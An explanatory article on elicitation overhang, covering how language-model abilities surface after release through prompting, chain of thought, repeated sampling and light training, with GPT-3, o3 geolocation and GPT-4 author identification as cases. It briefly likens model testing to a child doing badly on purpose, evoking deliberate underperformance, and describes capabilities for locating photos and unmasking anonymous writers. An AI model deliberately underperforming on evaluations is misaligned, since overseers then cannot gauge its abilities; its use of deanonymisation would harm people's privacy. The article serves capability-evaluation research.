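# Elicitation overhang: AI capabilities discovered after a model's release

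## What a latent capability is and how it comes to light

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, got most multi-step arithmetic problems wrong when users asked for the answer straight away, but got most of them right when users had it write out the intermediate steps first.

A latent capability is an ability that a model can support but that the usual ways of using it do not show. Elicitation is any effort to bring out such an ability, whether by rewording the request, generating many answers, adding tools or training the model a little further. People sometimes find a better method only months or years after a model's release. Until they do, the model has an elicitation overhang, meaning that a better method could raise its visible performance without anyone building a new model.

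### What users can change and what they cannot

A language model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training; GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. A model is considered the same as long as its weights don't change. The user supplies a prompt, which is any text for the model to continue. The model uses its weights and the prompt to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software then samples a token, which means picking one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next, unless the user turns the randomness off.

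Developers usually train a model in two stages. They first train it only to predict text, using huge amounts of it, which produces a base model. Post-training then adjusts the weights further, using examples of good answers or reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. After release, users can greatly extend what the model can do without changing its weights. They can build a scaffold, meaning software around the model that gives it tools, memory, repeated steps or copies of itself. They can also spend more inference compute, the computation used to run a model rather than train it. An easy way to do this is to have the model write a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning before its answer. Each written step gives the model another round of computation, and the next step can draw on the text already written.

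### Observed capability as a maximum

Let S(M, e) be the score that model M gets on a fixed set of tasks when people use it by method e, and let E(t) be the set of methods known at time t. The observed capability of M at time t is the best score that any known method gets from it:

O(t) = max over e in E(t) of S(M, e)

In this formula, only E changes with time, not M, so every rise in O after release comes from an addition to E. As a hypothetical example, consider a model released in January and a test of 100 problems.

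| Month | Method that users add to E | S(M, e) | O(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Ask for the answer directly | 20 | 20 |
| April | Ask for written steps before the answer | 55 | 55 |
| June | Put ten solved problems above the question | 48 | 55 |
| September | Draw forty answers with steps, take the commonest | 68 | 68 |
| December | Add a calculator and a round of checking | 88 | 88 |

The weights are the same in every row. Observed capability rises from 20 to 88 in three jumps. It stays flat in June because the new method is worse than an existing one, and it cannot fall because earlier methods remain available. Suppose the best feasible method would score 90. The elicitation gap, the difference between that score and the score under the method in use, is then 70 points in January and 2 in December. Users in January could not have known the gap was 70 points, because a model that could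 never score above 20 would have looked the same to them.

The formula simplifies what happens in practice. A method that costs a thousand times more per answer is hardly comparable with a direct question, so "feasible" has to mean feasible within some budget, and the budget people will accept changes as computing gets cheaper. Taking a maximum can also mislead. Someone who tries 500 prompts on the same 100 problems and keeps the best one has partly selected for luck, and should retest that prompt on fresh problems. The formula also treats light training as one more method applied to M, although such training slightly changes the weights.

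*LLM Capability Limits* (2026) extends the picture from one score to many kinds of task, treating capability as a region with many directions. Results so far mark an inner boundary of that region. Elicitation pushes this boundary outwards, and evaluations on new kinds of task explore directions that nobody had measured. Any surprise has to come from the space between the inner boundary and an outer one.

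### Three tests of whether the ability was already there

Calling a capability "latent" implies that it existed before anyone saw it, but researchers have not agreed on what that means. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that people usually infer a capability from success on tasks that supposedly require it, and asks for definitions that could distinguish absent, partly present and robust capabilities. It sketches two candidates. Under the first, a model has a capability if it approximates a certain function over a stated range of inputs. Under the second, some part of the network's internal computation must carry out that function. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes a third account from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in which a system can do something if and only if it would reliably succeed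 if it "tried". A model has no obvious counterpart to trying, and elicitation is in effect an attempt to create conditions in which failure would indicate that the model lacks the capability.

In practice, people who claim that an ability was already present rely on three kinds of evidence.

The simplest way to reveal a latent capability is to change the prompt. If a different wording turns failure into success while the weights stay fixed, the weights must already have held whatever the wording did not supply. The independent writer Gwern collected early cases in *GPT 3*, an essay from 2020 that he later extended. On Word in Context, a benchmark that asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, GPT-3 scored below chance in OpenAI's test. Better prompting raised its score above 70 percent, against 85 percent for the best system of the time. Its arithmetic also improved enormously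 when users put commas into long numbers. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that standard prompts masked the ability of large models on 7.7 percent of benchmark problems, where they trailed smaller ones, and that requiring short answers reversed the ranking. No single rule about prompting would have revealed both abilities, because GPT-3 needed to write more to do its sums and these models needed to write less.

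This evidence is disputable because a prompt can give the model information about how to do the task. Ten solved problems, for example, contain information about how to solve the eleventh. Gwern himself remarks that the longer the prompt, the more it resembles training, and at the extreme a prompt that includes the answer shows only that the model can copy. A commenter on the LessWrong post *we are likely in an ai overhang and this is bad* argues that writing a perfect prompt with detailed instructions for one task takes human labour and intelligence, which reduces how much of the work the model is doing. The request to "think step by step" largely avoids this objection because it contains nothing about any particular problem. *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), a survey, recounts its effect on GPT-3.

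Another sign of a latent ability is that right answers turn up among many samples. A model with a 2 percent chance of success on each try has an 87 percent chance of at least one success in 100 tries (1 − 0.98^100). Researchers call this figure pass@k, for k tries. It can make the model look more reliable than it is, but a user who tries once will almost always conclude that the model cannot do the task. Turning the randomness off can hide the ability completely. A participant in the forum thread *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that GPT-3 at temperature zero, the setting that always picks the most likely token, will keep giving the same wrong answer, even where drawing several answers and ranking them would give the right one nearly every time.

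Blind guessing on a four-option question produces at least one correct answer in ten tries 94 percent of the time, so a test for latent capability needs a threshold. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to set one. A model's "null set" contains the tasks on which its chance of success is negligible. Its "feasible set" contains the tasks on which that chance stays above a chosen margin, high enough for the model to solve them reliably in a finite number of tries. This definition excludes lucky guesses. Most arguments about latent ability concern the tasks in between, where results vary a great deal.

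The right margin depends on how the model will be used as much as on the model itself. One success in fifty is enough if a computer can check each answer, as it can with a proof or a program that must pass tests. If a person has to pick out the good answer, that person supplies part of the ability. Gwern reports reading 50 to 100 poems by GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, for each one worth keeping, and about five by GPT-3. The change reflects the difference between the models, but both figures also depend on his taste.

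The remaining test is that very little further training brings the ability out. A handful of examples cannot contain much, the reasoning goes, so if performance leaps after a handful, most of what the model needed was there already. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this into a measurable quantity. Let the model predict the answer to each training example before it trains on that example, and record its loss, which is the number of bits by which the correct answer surprised it. When training is over, measure the average loss on new examples. Excess description length is the sum, over the training examples, of the difference:

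EDL = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − final loss on new examples)

It counts the useful information that the model has taken from the data into its weights. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 examples bring a model's loss from 2 bits down to 0.2. If the loss falls to 0.2 after the first ten examples, the sum is at most 18 bits. If it declines evenly across all thousand, the sum is about 900. Both runs start and end at the same loss, but the first model needed only a little training to show the ability, while the second had to be taught it. Donoway and colleagues argue that this matters for safety because someone with little data and computing power can bring out a latent ability, whereas a missing one presents a higher and more predictable barrier.

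Excess description length does not settle every case. It depends on the training algorithm, so an ability might look latent under one optimiser and less so under another. Donoway and colleagues also show that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about which rule governs the data, and that learning the expected answer format produces an early improvement unrelated to acquiring the skill. There is also no natural threshold, in bits, between eliciting an ability and teaching it.

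Some of the best evidence that a model's weights can hold hidden abilities comes from training that covers them up. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes fine-tuning, meaning further training on a narrower set of examples, as adding a "wrapper" over what the model learned before. When the experimenters removed the wrapper, or trained the model to forget it, the model did well on its original task again. The paper defines a capability by what a simple linear readout can recover from the middle of the network, so a model can have a capability that leaves no trace in its output. It also notes that a model trained on a very broad collection of text is unlikely to lack every capability relevant to a new task. This complicates claims of discovery, because some useful capability is nearly always present and the dispute is over how much.

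### Whether a model with more steps or tools is a different system

The same objection applies to written steps, repeated samples and scaffolds. If a model fails when it must answer at once but succeeds with a thousand steps and a calculator, perhaps what succeeded is a larger system that includes the model.

Mathematical results support the objection in the case of written steps. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, does a limited amount of computation per token. Known results tend to place transformers that answer without intermediate steps inside a class of problems called TC⁰, roughly those that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve however long the input grows. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that intermediate steps extend this power by an amount that depends on how many steps the model may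 take. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer stays in a class close to TC⁰. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can recognise every regular language, meaning every pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can detect. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that with no limit on the steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. The transformer uses its generated text as the machine's tape, writing down the current state and the tape's contents as it carries out the machine's steps one at a time. So, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, there are problems that a transformer can solve with steps, given suitable weights, but cannot solve at once with any weights.

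This is a good reason to say "M with written steps can do X" instead of "M can do X", but a weaker reason to deny that the ability was latent in M. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* cautions that its positive results do not show that models can learn to use intermediate steps effectively. Extra steps allow more computation, but the weights determine whether the model does anything useful with it. A network with random weights would write only noise, however many steps it had. GPT-3 could use written steps because its training had already equipped it to.

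Attributing a capability to the model takes more care when it uses tools, since a calculator does the sums itself. A fair check is to put a weaker model in the same scaffold. If the weaker model does equally well, the scaffold explains the result, and if it fails, the stronger model was contributing something it already had. This distinction matters less when deciding whether to release a model, because users who get the weights, or access to them, can add steps and tools themselves, and O(t) includes whatever they then achieve.

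### Why a success counts for more than a failure

The best-known statement of the asymmetry is a heading in Gwern's GPT-3 essay, "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". He wrote that the question is whether any prompt works, which the failure of a given prompt does not answer. He compared testing GPT-3 to giving an IQ test to a child who dislikes the examiner. The child can easily do badly on purpose but is unlikely to do well by accident, so the examiner learns very little from a low score.

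M can do a task if some feasible method gets M to do it, so one working method is enough to establish the capability. The claim that M cannot do the task covers all feasible methods, including those outside E(t) because nobody has thought of them yet, so no list of failed attempts can establish it.

A success proves an ability only if the tester has ruled out luck, an answer hidden in the prompt, and a model that memorised the answer in training. Repeated failures are evidence that an ability is absent, but never proof. If a tester starts at even odds that an ability is present, and each of five independent methods would have a 30 percent chance of revealing it if present, five failures lower the probability to about 14 percent. In practice the methods are usually not independent. Five prompts in the same style tend to miss the same things, so they count for little more than one. A firm claim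 that an ability is absent has to rest on something other than testing. For example, we know without trying any prompts that a model does not contain a random password generated after its training ended.

### Other things called overhang

Jack Clark made an early use of the phrase "capability overhang" for undiscovered abilities in his newsletter, *Import AI 321* (2023), the week OpenAI announced GPT-4. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-4 had such an overhang, as GPT-3 had before it. He thought that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the true extent of the model's abilities at release. He expected people to find out over the following years by "a process of collective discovery", and called the uses visible in March 2023 "the comparatively dumb ones". He added that the full range of plausible misuse was therefore unknown too. This is a problem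 for iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems in small steps so that developers can fix problems in one system before releasing the next.

Clark uses "overhang" in the elicitation sense. So does the LessWrong post on AI overhang, which says that most of GPT-3's now-known abilities were unknown when OpenAI released it. Its commenters disagree about how much remains to be found in newer models. One guesses that the overhang has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now does much of the eliciting before release. The post's author replies that the gap remains and that people consistently underestimate it.

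In an older usage, a compute overhang exists when enough computers are already in place for a new algorithm to run at large scale as soon as someone invents it. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) compares this to the World Wide Web, which spread quickly in the 1990s because homes and offices already had computers and many had modems. The same idea appears in arguments about pausing AI development, where the fear is that chips will accumulate during the pause and progress will leap when it ends. A compute overhang can lead to a better M in the formula, while an elicitation overhang leaves M unchanged.

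Recently, "overhang" has most often meant slow adoption. Ethan Mollick's *The Overhang* (18 September 2026) defined the capability overhang as the gap between what models can do and what almost anyone does with them. Three days later, Ben Thompson's *Frontier Overhangs* (2026), on his site Stratechery, attributed such overhangs to how fast models improve, and suggested that a slower pace would conveniently give the leading companies time to close the gap. Wider adoption changes how many people use a method but doesn't change O(t), because E(t) already includes the method.

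In real cases the two senses are hard to separate. Mollick, a business professor, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a trailer for his new book, and the model built an animated scene in Blender, a complicated 3D modelling program that he had not known it could operate. He had found a latent capability if nobody else knew either, but if OpenAI's staff or other users already knew, his surprise was an example of slow adoption. Mimsical's *AI Is an Assistant, Not a Replacement*, a newsletter by a newspaper columnist, uses both senses. It describes a huge overhang of "undiscovered abilities", then a gap between what AI can do and what most people do with it. Its example is a recipe that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, found for producing finished programs without human intervention. The recipe added to E when its inventors got it working, and became a matter of adoption once they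 published it.

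## Step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the May 2020 paper in which OpenAI presented GPT-3, tested the model's arithmetic by putting solved sums in the prompt and asking for the answer to a new one. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80.2 percent of three-digit additions, but only 25 to 26 percent of four-digit sums and 9 to 10 percent of five-digit sums. It got 29.2 percent of two-digit multiplications right, and 21.3 percent of problems such as 9 × (7 + 5), which need only two operations on small numbers.

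The researchers checked whether GPT-3 had memorised its correct answers by searching the training data for the problems in their test. They found 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions and two of the 2,000 subtractions. The wrong answers often contained slips such as failing to carry a one, which they took as a sign that the model was working the sums out. So GPT-3 could largely do the individual steps at release. It seemed unable to string them together, but the researchers had tested only prompts in which the answer came straight after the question.

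### How players of a text game found the method

In June 2020 OpenAI began letting selected outsiders send prompts to GPT-3 over the internet. GPT-3 also ran AI Dungeon, under the name Dragon. In this text adventure game, the player types what a character does or says and the model writes what happens next. Users of the game and of OpenAI's service found that GPT-3 failed most multiplication problems when they asked directly, but could solve them if they set up a scene in which a character talked through the problem one step at a time. Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* dates the discovery to July 2020. The trick required no access to the model's weights, and nobody had predicted that it would work.

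Zachary Robertson described a more deliberate version in a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*. Robertson got GPT-3 to sum a list recursively, by repeatedly reducing the problem to summing a shorter list, and used separate AI Dungeon sessions for different parts of the task. Robertson called the idea unoriginal and the method slow, and estimated that any patient person could reproduce it in an hour. Finding the prompts was harder. In the comments, someone who had written them called the work "not trivial" and said they had almost quit several times.

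The Atlantic covered the episode in April 2026 in Reisner's *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning* (as listed in Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*). Players tend to share the sessions that work, so the 2020 reports show that GPT-3 could solve such problems but not how often it did.

### Why written steps help

*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) attributed language models' trouble with long calculations at least partly to the transformer's fixed amount of computation per token. If a model has to answer immediately, it can use no more computation on a hard problem than on an easy one.

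In the earlier example, 9 × (7 + 5), a model that must answer at once has to compute 12, hold it among its internal values and multiply it by 9 before it starts the answer. If it first writes "7 + 5 = 12", later passes can read the 12 from the text, and only 9 × 12 remains. Nye and colleagues called this use of text as working memory a scratchpad. They also expected small inaccuracies to build up less, because an internal value can be slightly off and drift further with each operation, while written digits are discrete. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the scratchpad grows with the computation and becomes hard to use reliably over long sequences.

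If each step of a solution succeeds with probability P, and one wrong step spoils everything after it, a solution of n steps is right with probability Pⁿ. At 90 percent per step, a five-step solution is right 59 percent of the time and a ten-step solution 35 percent. At 99 percent per step, the figures are 95 and 90 percent. Gwern uses this toy model in *NN Inner Monologue* to explain why a prompt can do more than a larger model. Breaking a problem into easier steps raises P, and getting the same improvement in direct answers might take a model more than ten times the size.

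The arithmetic may also explain why small models gain nothing from writing steps. A model that gets each step right 60 percent of the time would get a five-step solution right about 8 percent of the time, which is little better than guessing. This calculation is rough because it assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one.

It is less obvious why GPT-3 did not write out its steps unprompted. Gwern guesses that people rarely show their working in the kind of text it learned from, so a model trained to imitate that text goes straight from question to answer.

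Models can now do more computation without writing it out than they could then, but the amount is still limited. Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in a paper listed in Gwern's directory, estimated that frontier models without a chain of thought can solve problems about three minutes long half the time. Newer designs may raise this limit. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called "recurrent depth", which frees it from the sequential thinking of most reasoning models.

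### Researchers measure the effect

Nye and colleagues posted their results on 30 November 2021, sixteen months after the players' discovery. They used Google's language models, which had 2 million to 137 billion parameters (weights), rather than GPT-3. In most of their experiments, they trained the models to write out steps. Models trained on sums of up to eight digits without a scratchpad failed completely on nine and ten digits, while among models trained with a scratchpad, larger ones did better.

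Their tests without further training bear more directly on latent ability. Given four solved examples, the 137-billion-parameter model evaluated polynomials correctly 8.8 percent of the time when it answered directly and 20.1 percent with a scratchpad. On predicting the output of short Python programs, the scores were 11 and 26.5 percent. The 26.5 percent depended on a change to the marking rule. The original rule required a variable called "output" in the final line, but the model kept the program's own variable name and scored roughly zero, so a marking rule can evidently hide an ability as well as a prompt can.

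Writing out intermediate steps did not always help. When Nye and colleagues trained the model on only 374 human-written programming tasks, it predicted 5 percent of outputs correctly with a scratchpad and 10 percent without.

Wei, Wang and colleagues introduced the name "chain of thought" in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, first posted in January 2022. For most of their arithmetic tests, they wrote eight example questions with full worked solutions and put them above each test question. They compared this with the usual prompt, whose examples show only the final answers. They did no training and always took the model's most likely next token. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems.

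| Model | Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (Google) | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| LaMDA (Google) | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI, a later GPT-3) | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| code-davinci-002 (OpenAI's Codex) | not stated | 19.7 | 63.1 |

The gain appeared only in large models. The smallest PaLM did slightly worse when it reasoned in steps, and Wei and colleagues found the small models' chains of thought fluent but illogical. The gain also appeared only on problems that needed several steps. On the easiest set, whose problems took one operation, reasoning in steps lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy from 90.9 to 88.8 percent.

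Three variations tested on LaMDA helped to isolate why writing out the steps raised its GSM8K score from 6.5 percent with the ordinary prompt to 14.3 percent. In the first, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, as many as there were characters in the required equation. This gave it extra tokens to compute with but no written reasoning, and it scored 6.4 percent. In the second, it wrote the steps after the answer and scored 6.1 percent, which counts against the idea that the examples merely reminded the model of relevant knowledge. In the third, it wrote only the equation before the answer and scored 5.4 percent, although this did help on simpler problems. The benefit therefore came from the steps the model wrote before answering, not from the extra computation alone.

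On arithmetic, examples written by three different people all beat the ordinary prompt. The wording of the examples mattered more on other tasks. When LaMDA had to track whether a coin was still heads up after several people had or had not flipped it, it scored 99.6 percent with one author's examples and 71.4 percent with another's, compared with 50 percent with the ordinary prompt. Wei and colleagues also tried to get language models to reverse a list of five items. Two of the researchers failed to write a prompt that worked, despite their best efforts, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. Without the third researcher's prompt, they would reasonably have concluded that the models could not do it.

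In May 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that adding "Let's think step by step" after the question was enough to elicit step-by-step reasoning without any examples. They ran the model twice, first to produce the reasoning and then, with that reasoning in the prompt, to state a final answer in the right format. With text-davinci-002, the phrase raised accuracy from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K and from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on MultiArith, another set of multi-step word problems.

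Kojima and colleagues then tried sixteen phrases on MultiArith. "Let's think" alone gave 57.5 percent, "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8 and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5, so the improvement depended on wording that encouraged reasoning. "Let's think step by step" did not help with common-sense questions. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, it at first seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7 to 54.8 percent. But when they asked for the final answer in a plainer way, the model scored 54.3 percent without the phrase and 52.3 with it. The apparent gain came entirely from the first baseline, where the request for an answer had worked poorly with the model.

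Not every way of splitting up a problem works either. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) reports that when GPT-3 had to break each number into units, tens, hundreds and so on before adding, it did worse than in OpenAI's original test. GPT-2, a much smaller model, did very well on four- and five-digit sums with the same decomposition after training on the method.

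Suzgun and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*, studied how chain-of-thought prompting changes the relation between a model's size and its score. They tested PaLM, with no additional training, on especially hard tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. One task, "Web of Lies", gives a series of claims about who lies and who tells the truth, and asks whether a particular person is truthful. With ordinary prompts, PaLM scored 50 percent, which is chance, at every size. With chain-of-thought prompts, its score rose smoothly from about 45 percent in the smallest model to about 100 percent in the largest. Each larger model was more capable of the task than the last, but someone who saw only the scores from ordinary prompts would have concluded that size made no difference.

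### What the original weights gained

Almost none of these numbers come from the GPT-3 that OpenAI described in May 2020. Suzgun's curves come from PaLM. Wei and colleagues' GPT-3 results come from text-davinci-002, which they presumed to be an InstructGPT model, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. If that later training supplied the ability to reason in steps, the experiments would be weak evidence of what the 2020 model could do at release.

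In the spring of 2022, Kojima and colleagues tested the original 2020 GPT-3 weights, which OpenAI still offered as davinci, alongside two later versions. They used MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. In a typical one, Kaleb buys 14 boxes of chocolates and gives away 5, and the model must work out how many pieces he has left if each box holds 6. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

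| Prompt | Original GPT-3 (davinci) | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.3 | 8.0 | 17.7 |
| Eight examples, answers only | 8.1 | 14.0 | 33.7 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 19.0 | 47.8 | 78.7 |
| Eight examples with steps | 44.3 | 36.8 | 93.0 |

GPT-3's well-known jump from mostly wrong to mostly right answers happened in text-davinci-002. The 2020 model's score rose more than fivefold, from 8.1 to 44.3 percent, with the best prompt in the table and no change to the weights. It still got more than half the problems wrong, but the gain shows that a substantial part of the ability was there at release.

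How much of the skill was already in the model depends on how much the prompt contributed. The rise from 3.3 to 19.0 percent is hard to attribute to anything except the weights, because the phrase that produced it is the same for every problem. The eight worked solutions may have taught some of the method. When Kojima and colleagues replaced the arithmetic examples with worked common-sense questions, text-davinci-002's accuracy on MultiArith fell from 88.2 to 27.0 percent, so the choice of examples matters. However, the three smaller original GPT-3 models, with 0.3, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, scored only 4.3, 1.8 and 6.3 percent with the same arithmetic examples. They should have gained too if the prompt had supplied most of the skill.

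The 44.3 percent score is a lower bound on what the original GPT-3 could do, because Kojima and colleagues tried only a few methods on it. With PaLM, sampling forty chains of thought and taking the most common answer raised the MultiArith score from 66.1 to 89.0 percent. The same method might have raised the original GPT-3's score.

The remaining 49 points between the original and text-davinci-002, under the same worked examples, came from OpenAI's later training. Kojima and colleagues note that the fine-tuning data for text-davinci-002 ran to June 2021, almost a year after players had begun sharing the trick, so the data could have included examples of it. They thought memorisation was unlikely to explain the gains, because the gains appeared in every recent large model they tried, and they found nothing in the published description of InstructGPT's data that aimed at multi-step reasoning.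 OpenAI has not released enough detail to settle the matter. The evidence supports a latent ability worth at least 36 points on this benchmark, which later training more than doubled.

### The "Yo be real" prompt

Other prompts of the period also seemed to reveal hidden abilities, but some of these findings held up less well. A LessWrong user called rictic reported that GPT-3 could often tell sensible questions from nonsense if the prompt instructed it to answer nonsense with "yo be real". Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. If so, it would also reject sensible but odd questions.

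Davis (2022) changed the prompt to allow three kinds of reply: an answer, "I don't know" for a sensible question that GPT-3 could not answer, and "yo be real" for nonsense. He added three examples and published every question he ran with the new prompt. GPT-3 rightly rejected a question about the name of the prophet Amos's pet lobster. But it also replied "Yo be real" to two sensible questions. One was whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, which has a definite answer, and the other was whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. GPT-3 often replied "I don't know" to easy questions, such as whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. When it gave an answer, it was right five times and wrong twice.

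Davis judged GPT-3 better than chance at telling the three categories apart but "certainly not reliable", and stressed that his sample was very small. He did not state which version of GPT-3 he used. When he ran some of the questions with rictic's exact wording, GPT-3 still rejected those it had rejected before, but gave wrong answers where it had previously replied "I don't know". Rictic's prompt had changed the model's behaviour on the examples that made the prompt famous, but that behaviour seems to have depended on how strange a question sounded.

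Another prompt might have done better, but Davis's tests suggest checking any claimed discovery on cases where the ability and a superficial imitation of it would give different results. Wei and colleagues did something similar for chain of thought when they read fifty of LaMDA's correct solutions to GSM8K problems. The reasoning was sound in nearly all of them, so the model was not reaching right answers by luck. They attributed this partly to the difficulty of guessing a free-form number, and added that models were much more likely to reach the right answer through bad reasoning on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

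### How sudden the change was

In July 2020, a player saw GPT-3 fail a problem, then solve it a minute later when a character in the story talked it through. The technique took much longer to become widely known. In his note *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, the researcher and software designer Andy Matuschak counts 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and Wei and colleagues' paper, although May 2020 to January 2022 is closer to 20. He concludes that people found out a year and a half later that a public model was much more capable than they had thought, and that reliable testing before release may therefore be impossible.

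Users found the method within weeks, but academic researchers did not name it or measure its effect for another year and a half, although enthusiasts were discussing it openly throughout. An organisation that watched how players used the model could have known about the method in the summer of 2020, while one that waited for published benchmarks would have seen scores jump in January 2022 with no obvious new model to account for it.

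Matuschak's conclusion about testing is also stronger than this case justifies. The method took almost no effort, and OpenAI could have tried it in May 2020 had anyone thought of it. The GPT-3 paper contained a clue, since the model added two-digit numbers perfectly but failed four times in five on problems like 9 × (7 + 5), an odd gap between its performance on single steps and on problems that combine them. But the trend across model sizes gave no sign of this benefit, because the small models that were easiest to experiment on gained nothing from writing out steps.

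Building step-by-step reasoning into training took longer still. *NN Inner Monologue* reports that training models on text containing such steps had become standard by 2023. Specially trained "large reasoning models" were still new in 2024, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), and scientists still disagree about whether what they do counts as reasoning. The same essay reports that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt in May 2026. Developers now train such models to produce the steps that players once had to prompt for, so this gap mostly closes before release.

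## Abilities found after release, 2023 to 2026

Developers now train models to reason in steps before release, but people have kept finding other abilities in models already in use. A sound case of late discovery needs unchanged model weights, a date when people could first use the model, and a later date when someone demonstrated the ability. It also matters what the finder did differently, how much the model's results improved, and whether the developer already knew. Several well-known examples fail on one of these points, usually because the ability came from a new model.

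### Locating photographs with o3

OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model that accepts images, on 16 April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* recounts that later that month the journalist Kelsey Piper gave it a photograph of a beach and it named the exact spot, Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. On 26 April Willison (2025) described a similar test in *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, using the prompt "Guess where this photo was taken". He first had to turn off ChatGPT's memory, because o3 otherwise took hints from his earlier conversations.

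Two days later Willison (2025) reported on a match between o3 and Sam Patterson, a strong player of GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a street photograph was taken. The model won narrowly on points, although its guess was better in only two of the five rounds. Patterson also planted false GPS coordinates in the image files, and o3 identified them as inconsistent with the scene.

Piper had built a very long prompt by asking o3, after each mistake, how it could have avoided it. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge reported that o3 played much worse without the right prompt, and many people took this as proof that clever prompting brings out new abilities. Nobody seems to have checked until the following year, when Goedecke's *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* tested o3 on 200 photographs with Piper's prompt and with a short one.

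| Model and prompt | Median error (km) | Photos placed within 25 km | Within 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, short prompt | 83.2 | 58 | 109 |
| o3, Piper's prompt | 102.3 | 59 | 99 |
| GPT-5.4, short prompt | 163.3 | 26 | 74 |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 156.5 | 39 | 77 |

A gap of ten photographs in 200 could easily be chance, so these figures don't show that the long prompt did harm. They do rule out a large benefit on ordinary outdoor scenes, though the prompt might still help with the hardest pictures. All the photographs came from public collections, so some may have been in the models' training data, but that would affect the absolute scores more than the comparison between prompts.

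So from the day of its release, o3 could identify where a photograph was taken without a special prompt. Goedecke attributes the false story to users who add an elaborate prompt to a model that is already good at a task, then credit the prompt for the result. None of these accounts establishes whether OpenAI knew of the ability beforehand.

The newer models did worse, which suggests that a new release may not keep all the abilities of the last. But Goedecke tried only the short prompt on them, so their results are weaker evidence of what they can do than o3's successes are of what o3 can do.

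### Naming the author of an unsigned text

In March 2023 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 that it had post-trained to be a helpful assistant. It also gave some researchers access to the base model, and a few of them noticed that the model could tell who had written an unsigned text. In 2024 the pseudonymous researcher janus turned these anecdotes into a test that anyone with the same access could repeat.

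Janus took two new comments from a forum discussion, one by Gwern and one by the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes, and put each into a template that ended with "comment by". For the next token, GPT-4 gave Gwern's name a probability of about 92 percent after his comment and Barnes's name about 6 percent after hers. Memorisation cannot explain this, because both people wrote their comments after GPT-4's training.

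The 92 percent appears to be the sum of 84.6 percent for the token "gw" and 7.5 percent for a capital "G", which could begin other names. Gwern has also published an enormous amount of text that a model could learn from, and the subject of the discussion narrows the candidates to people who comment on such forums. Six percent for Barnes would be of little use for unmasking her, though it is far above chance when thousands of people might have written the comment. Two comments are also a tiny sample.

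The changes were access to the base model and a prompt that had it continue a document instead of answering a question. People who had used both kinds of model reported that base models did this better than chat models, so post-training may have hidden an existing ability. Janus did not run a chat version on the same two comments, so the size of the gain is unknown.

Newspapers covered the ability to identify authors from their writing only in 2026. According to the data visualisation site FlowingData, Piper tests each new model by asking it who wrote a set of texts, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 was the first to name every author correctly. Megan McArdle, a Washington Post columnist, then gave Claude 1,132 words of her unpublished, abandoned science fiction novel, and it identified her. Because Piper gives every new model the same test, Opus 4.7's perfect score reflects a better model rather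 than the late discovery of an existing ability. The GPT-4 test had already shown a weaker form of the ability two years earlier.

### Mathematical problems that users solved

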